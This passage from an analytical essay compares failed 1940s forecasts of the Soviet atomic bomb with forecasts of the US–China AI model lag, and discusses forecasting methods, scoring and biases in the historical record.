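A leader that needs four years to install its sensors has to guess whether its lead will last that long. American officials faced a similar question in 1945, when they tried to predict how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin's essay on these predictions, points out that the forecast should have been fairly easy. The forecasters had one rival to watch and one weapon to think about, and had just built that weapon themselves.

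### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Almost everyone had expected it later.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 | 3 to 6 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
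| Groves again | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 1947 | Almost 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 to September 1949 | Mid-1953 | Almost 4 years too late |

Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on the list and made the worst forecast. He had quietly bought 97 percent of the world's known uranium for the United States and its allies, and he doubted that a ruined Soviet economy could build a nuclear industry. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles, since uranium and industry slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves did not foresee how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice to overcome them. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

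The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. Their forecasts came closer partly by luck. They underestimated both the industrial obstacles and Stalin's determination, and the two errors partly canceled out. Not all of their forecasts were good. In 1948 Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer expected them to need "a long time," and later admitted, "This was a bad guess."

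The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as its analysts did more work on it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the forecast from October 1946, when the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and again on September 20, three weeks after it. Burr (2009) attributes the September estimate to the analysts having little to do with scientific intelligence work.

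The analysts' main mistake was to trust prewar geological surveys, which showed very little Soviet uranium. A source at a chemical plant in eastern Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use on such a scale except in making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that the shipments could support two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the reactors could not be running because the surveys showed too little ore to supply them. They also assumed that the Soviets would build a bomb no faster than the Americans had. They called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for the first Soviet test, which took place five months earlier.

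After the test, the CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months." That was roughly true of the agency's earliest possible date, but not of the date it had called most probable.

### Forecasts about AI

A few forecasts about AI have been precise enough to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

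RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), posted on a forecasting site in October 2024, asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three of Arena's general ranking within a year. The 88 forecasters' final estimate was 30 percent. DeepSeek-R1 reached third place on January 23, 2025, less than four months after the question opened.

That March, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic* (2025) put the chance at 65 percent for the end of the month, and a Chinese model did finish ahead. Metaculus asked the same question about OpenAI in *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) and about Google in a third version. Chinese models finished behind those of both companies.

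| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model in Arena's top three within 12 months | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Chinese model above all of Anthropic's | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chinese model above all of OpenAI's | 26% | No | 0.07 |
| Chinese model above all of Google's | 25% | No | 0.06 |

The first forecast did much worse than a coin toss, but a single miss doesn't show that the forecasters lacked skill, since events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten. The other three did well, but they covered less than three weeks, and most of the relevant models were already on the leaderboard.

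A forecast can also come true for the wrong reason. In late 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's estimate that the best open models were about a year behind closed ones, and suggested that Meta's next model, Llama 4, could narrow the gap. The gap narrowed within months, but the cause was DeepSeek-R1, which came out before Llama 4.

The most disputable score is for a prediction made in October 2025 by the State of AI Report, a yearly survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. It predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard within a year. *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, the report's page explaining the prediction, required first place on a broad ranking and added that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." In July 2026 Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development board. The report graded the prediction a hit, while noting that this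 was one task and not overall supremacy, but the prediction was a miss by the standard on the report's own page.

### Three ways to make a forecast

The simplest method is to average past cases. This keeps a forecaster from treating the present case as unique, but the forecaster has to decide which cases are similar. In 1945, a forecaster had only two attempts to build an atomic bomb to use as evidence, the American one, which took about three and a half years, and the German one, which failed. Brow's three military leads average between seven and eight years, while Epoch AI's lags for Chinese models average seven months. Anyone forecasting a lead in AI-designed weapons could defend using either figure.

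A forecaster can instead measure the current lag or gap and extend its recent trend. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. If the gap had kept shrinking by 3 points a month, it would have closed in August. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still put it at around 3 percent, though possibly on different tests. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), published the same month, described the frontier as a race between three American companies.

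Trends can also reverse. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent by March 2026. Anyone who had extended the trend in August 2024 would have expected open models to move ahead.

The third method is to model what causes the lag, as Gan does with imitation and research. Only this method can show what a new policy would change, but a wrong input can spoil the result. The CIA also used a causal model for its forecast. The agency was right that a country can't build a bomb without uranium, but its figure for Soviet uranium was wrong. In Gan's model, the doubtful input is the share of the follower's progress that comes from imitation, which nobody has measured.

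### A worked forecast

Suppose an American company released a frontier model in mid-November 2026, and a Chinese model counts as matching it once its ECI score is no more than one point lower. Epoch AI has recorded lags of 4 to 14 months since 2023, which would put the match between March 2027 and January 2028. The seven-month average would put it in June 2027.

The late end of that range depends on one case, the long wait for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. The six Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026 listed earlier each equaled an American model that was 3.8 to 7.6 months old. Lags of that length would put the match between March and early July. But these figures tend to understate the lag, because they count only the newest American model that each release equaled. June is a reasonable central guess, though the match could come further after June than before it.

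Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how far new developments would move the date. Suppose the leader gains 15 ECI points a year, and the follower is seven months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped improving. Imitation then supplies 70 percent of the follower's progress and closes 10 percent of the gap each month. The table assumes that each change takes full effect on the day of the release. The estimates were calculated with the simple version of the model and don't appear in Gan's paper.

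| Change | Match with the November model | Lag in the long run | Capability gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months (mid-June 2027) | 7.0 months | 8.8 points |
| Export rule cuts the follower's own research by a quarter | 7.4 months (late June) | 7.8 months | 9.7 points |
| New distillation route speeds up imitation by half | 5.7 months (early May) | 4.7 months | 5.8 points |
| AI doubles the pace of research on both sides | 4.8 months (mid-April) | 7.0 months | 17.5 points |
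| AI doubles only the leader's pace | 5.7 months (early May) | 8.5 months | 21.3 points |

In this model, the export rule moves the date by less than two weeks because most of the follower's progress comes from imitation. A real rule would probably do even less by June, since Chinese developers would keep the chips they already had. The distillation route matters more, though the figure of one-half is a guess. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that analysts don't think distillation is the only explanation for the Chinese companies' progress. If the companies' own efficiency explains more of that progress, a new route would help less.

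If research speeds up on both sides, the match comes two months earlier but the long-run gap doubles. An early match would therefore not by itself mean that China was catching up.

The last row is the least reliable. In it, the follower matches the November model sooner even though only the leader has sped up, because the forecasting model assumes that a wider gap always gives the follower more to copy. If the leader kept its new methods secret, the follower would continue at its old pace and match the November model in June, as before. Such a speed-up is a real possibility. According to Anthropic figures cited by Benaich, Claude led 26 percent of the company's measured research on its models in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still setting the tasks.

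None of these changes moves the match by more than about two months, while past lags vary by ten months. The forecaster's choice of past cases therefore matters more than the adjustments.

### Why the record misleads

Averages of past leads leave out the leads that haven't ended. For example, a list of completed leads would omit ASML's lead in EUV machines, which has lasted about 20 years. In AI, *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each record-setting open model with the closed model it equaled and finds lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months, but this comparison omits closed models that no open model has equaled.

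Suppose four leads ended after 4, 5, 6 and 9 months, and two others are still running after 8 and 10. The four finished leads average 6 months, but all six add up to 42 months so far, or one ending for every 10.5 months of lead. If a lead is equally likely to end in any month, 10.5 months is the better estimate of how long one lasts. Real leads are probably less likely to end in their first few months, which would make 10.5 months too long, but the 6-month average is clearly too short because it leaves out the leads still running.

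Historians and journalists also tend to pick their examples after they know how things turned out. The forecasts of the Soviet bomb are famous because they were so wrong. Gordin mentions a much less famous forecast from 1964, when the American government announced a Chinese bomb test a few weeks before it happened. The best protection against this bias is a list of forecasts that someone wrote down beforehand and graded whether or not they came true. The State of AI Report keeps such a list, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made since 2018.

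People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a follower has caught up. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* treats DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, as the equal of GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and pairs the same model with Claude 3 Opus, which gives a lag of almost ten months. Gordin finds the same problem in American predictions in the 1940s that the Soviets would have a bomb in "five years." Some may have meant a working reactor, others a first test and others a usable stockpile. Many still said "five years" in 1947 and 1949 without noticing that the predicted date had moved.

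Followers hide their programs, and an outsider who finds part of one may misread it. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the agency tracked Soviet production of heavy water, which some reactors need to make plutonium. The CIA did not know that the Soviets had chosen a reactor that used graphite instead. A Chinese AI developer could match the November model in April but not release its own until July, and outsiders would record July as the date it caught up.

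A forecast may also miss because a government acts on it. The Soviet Union kept its first test secret because it feared that the news would spur the United States to build weapons faster, and after President Truman announced the test, an official American report did call for a huge increase in military spending. In AI, Chow reported in July 2026 that China's progress was already putting pressure on American policy. If a forecast of a match in June 2027 persuades Washington to cut off distillation and the match comes in September, the forecast will look wrong even if the match would have come in June without the cutoff. Forecasters can allow for this by giving two dates, one under current policy and one under a stricter policy.

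### Telling a shrinking lag from noise

Chinese models set new national records so rarely that a small change in the lag is almost impossible to detect. The six releases listed earlier came out over 18 months, or about four a year, and their lags have a standard deviation of 1.4 months. The rule of thumb given earlier for the trial of engineering teams, n ≈ 16(σ/Δ)², applies here too. Detecting a one-month fall would take about 31 releases before the change and 31 after it, or almost eight years on each side. Detecting a three-month fall would take only about four releases, or one year, on each side. Measuring the lag daily doesn't help, because it nearly always just grows by one day each day.

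The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Alibaba's September 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, a score of 145.3, with a range of 139.8 to 153.2. That range is more than 13 points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the range covers almost a year of progress.

Several short lags in a row from different Chinese developers would be better evidence of a real change than one striking release. A real change should also shorten the longest lags, which are measured just before each big Chinese release. If those don't shrink, the follower may only have timed one release well.

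A real change in the lag should also show up on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. If the lag shrinks only on public benchmarks, developers may just have got better at preparing for them.

Researchers should also measure the capability gap, since faster research on both sides can produce an early match. In the worked forecast, the old average predicts a match in June 2027, so a match then would give us almost no new information. A match before mid-February, within three months of the release, would be faster than any Epoch AI has recorded between the two countries. That would be a good reason to suspect that something had changed, and the next two or three Chinese releases could confirm it.
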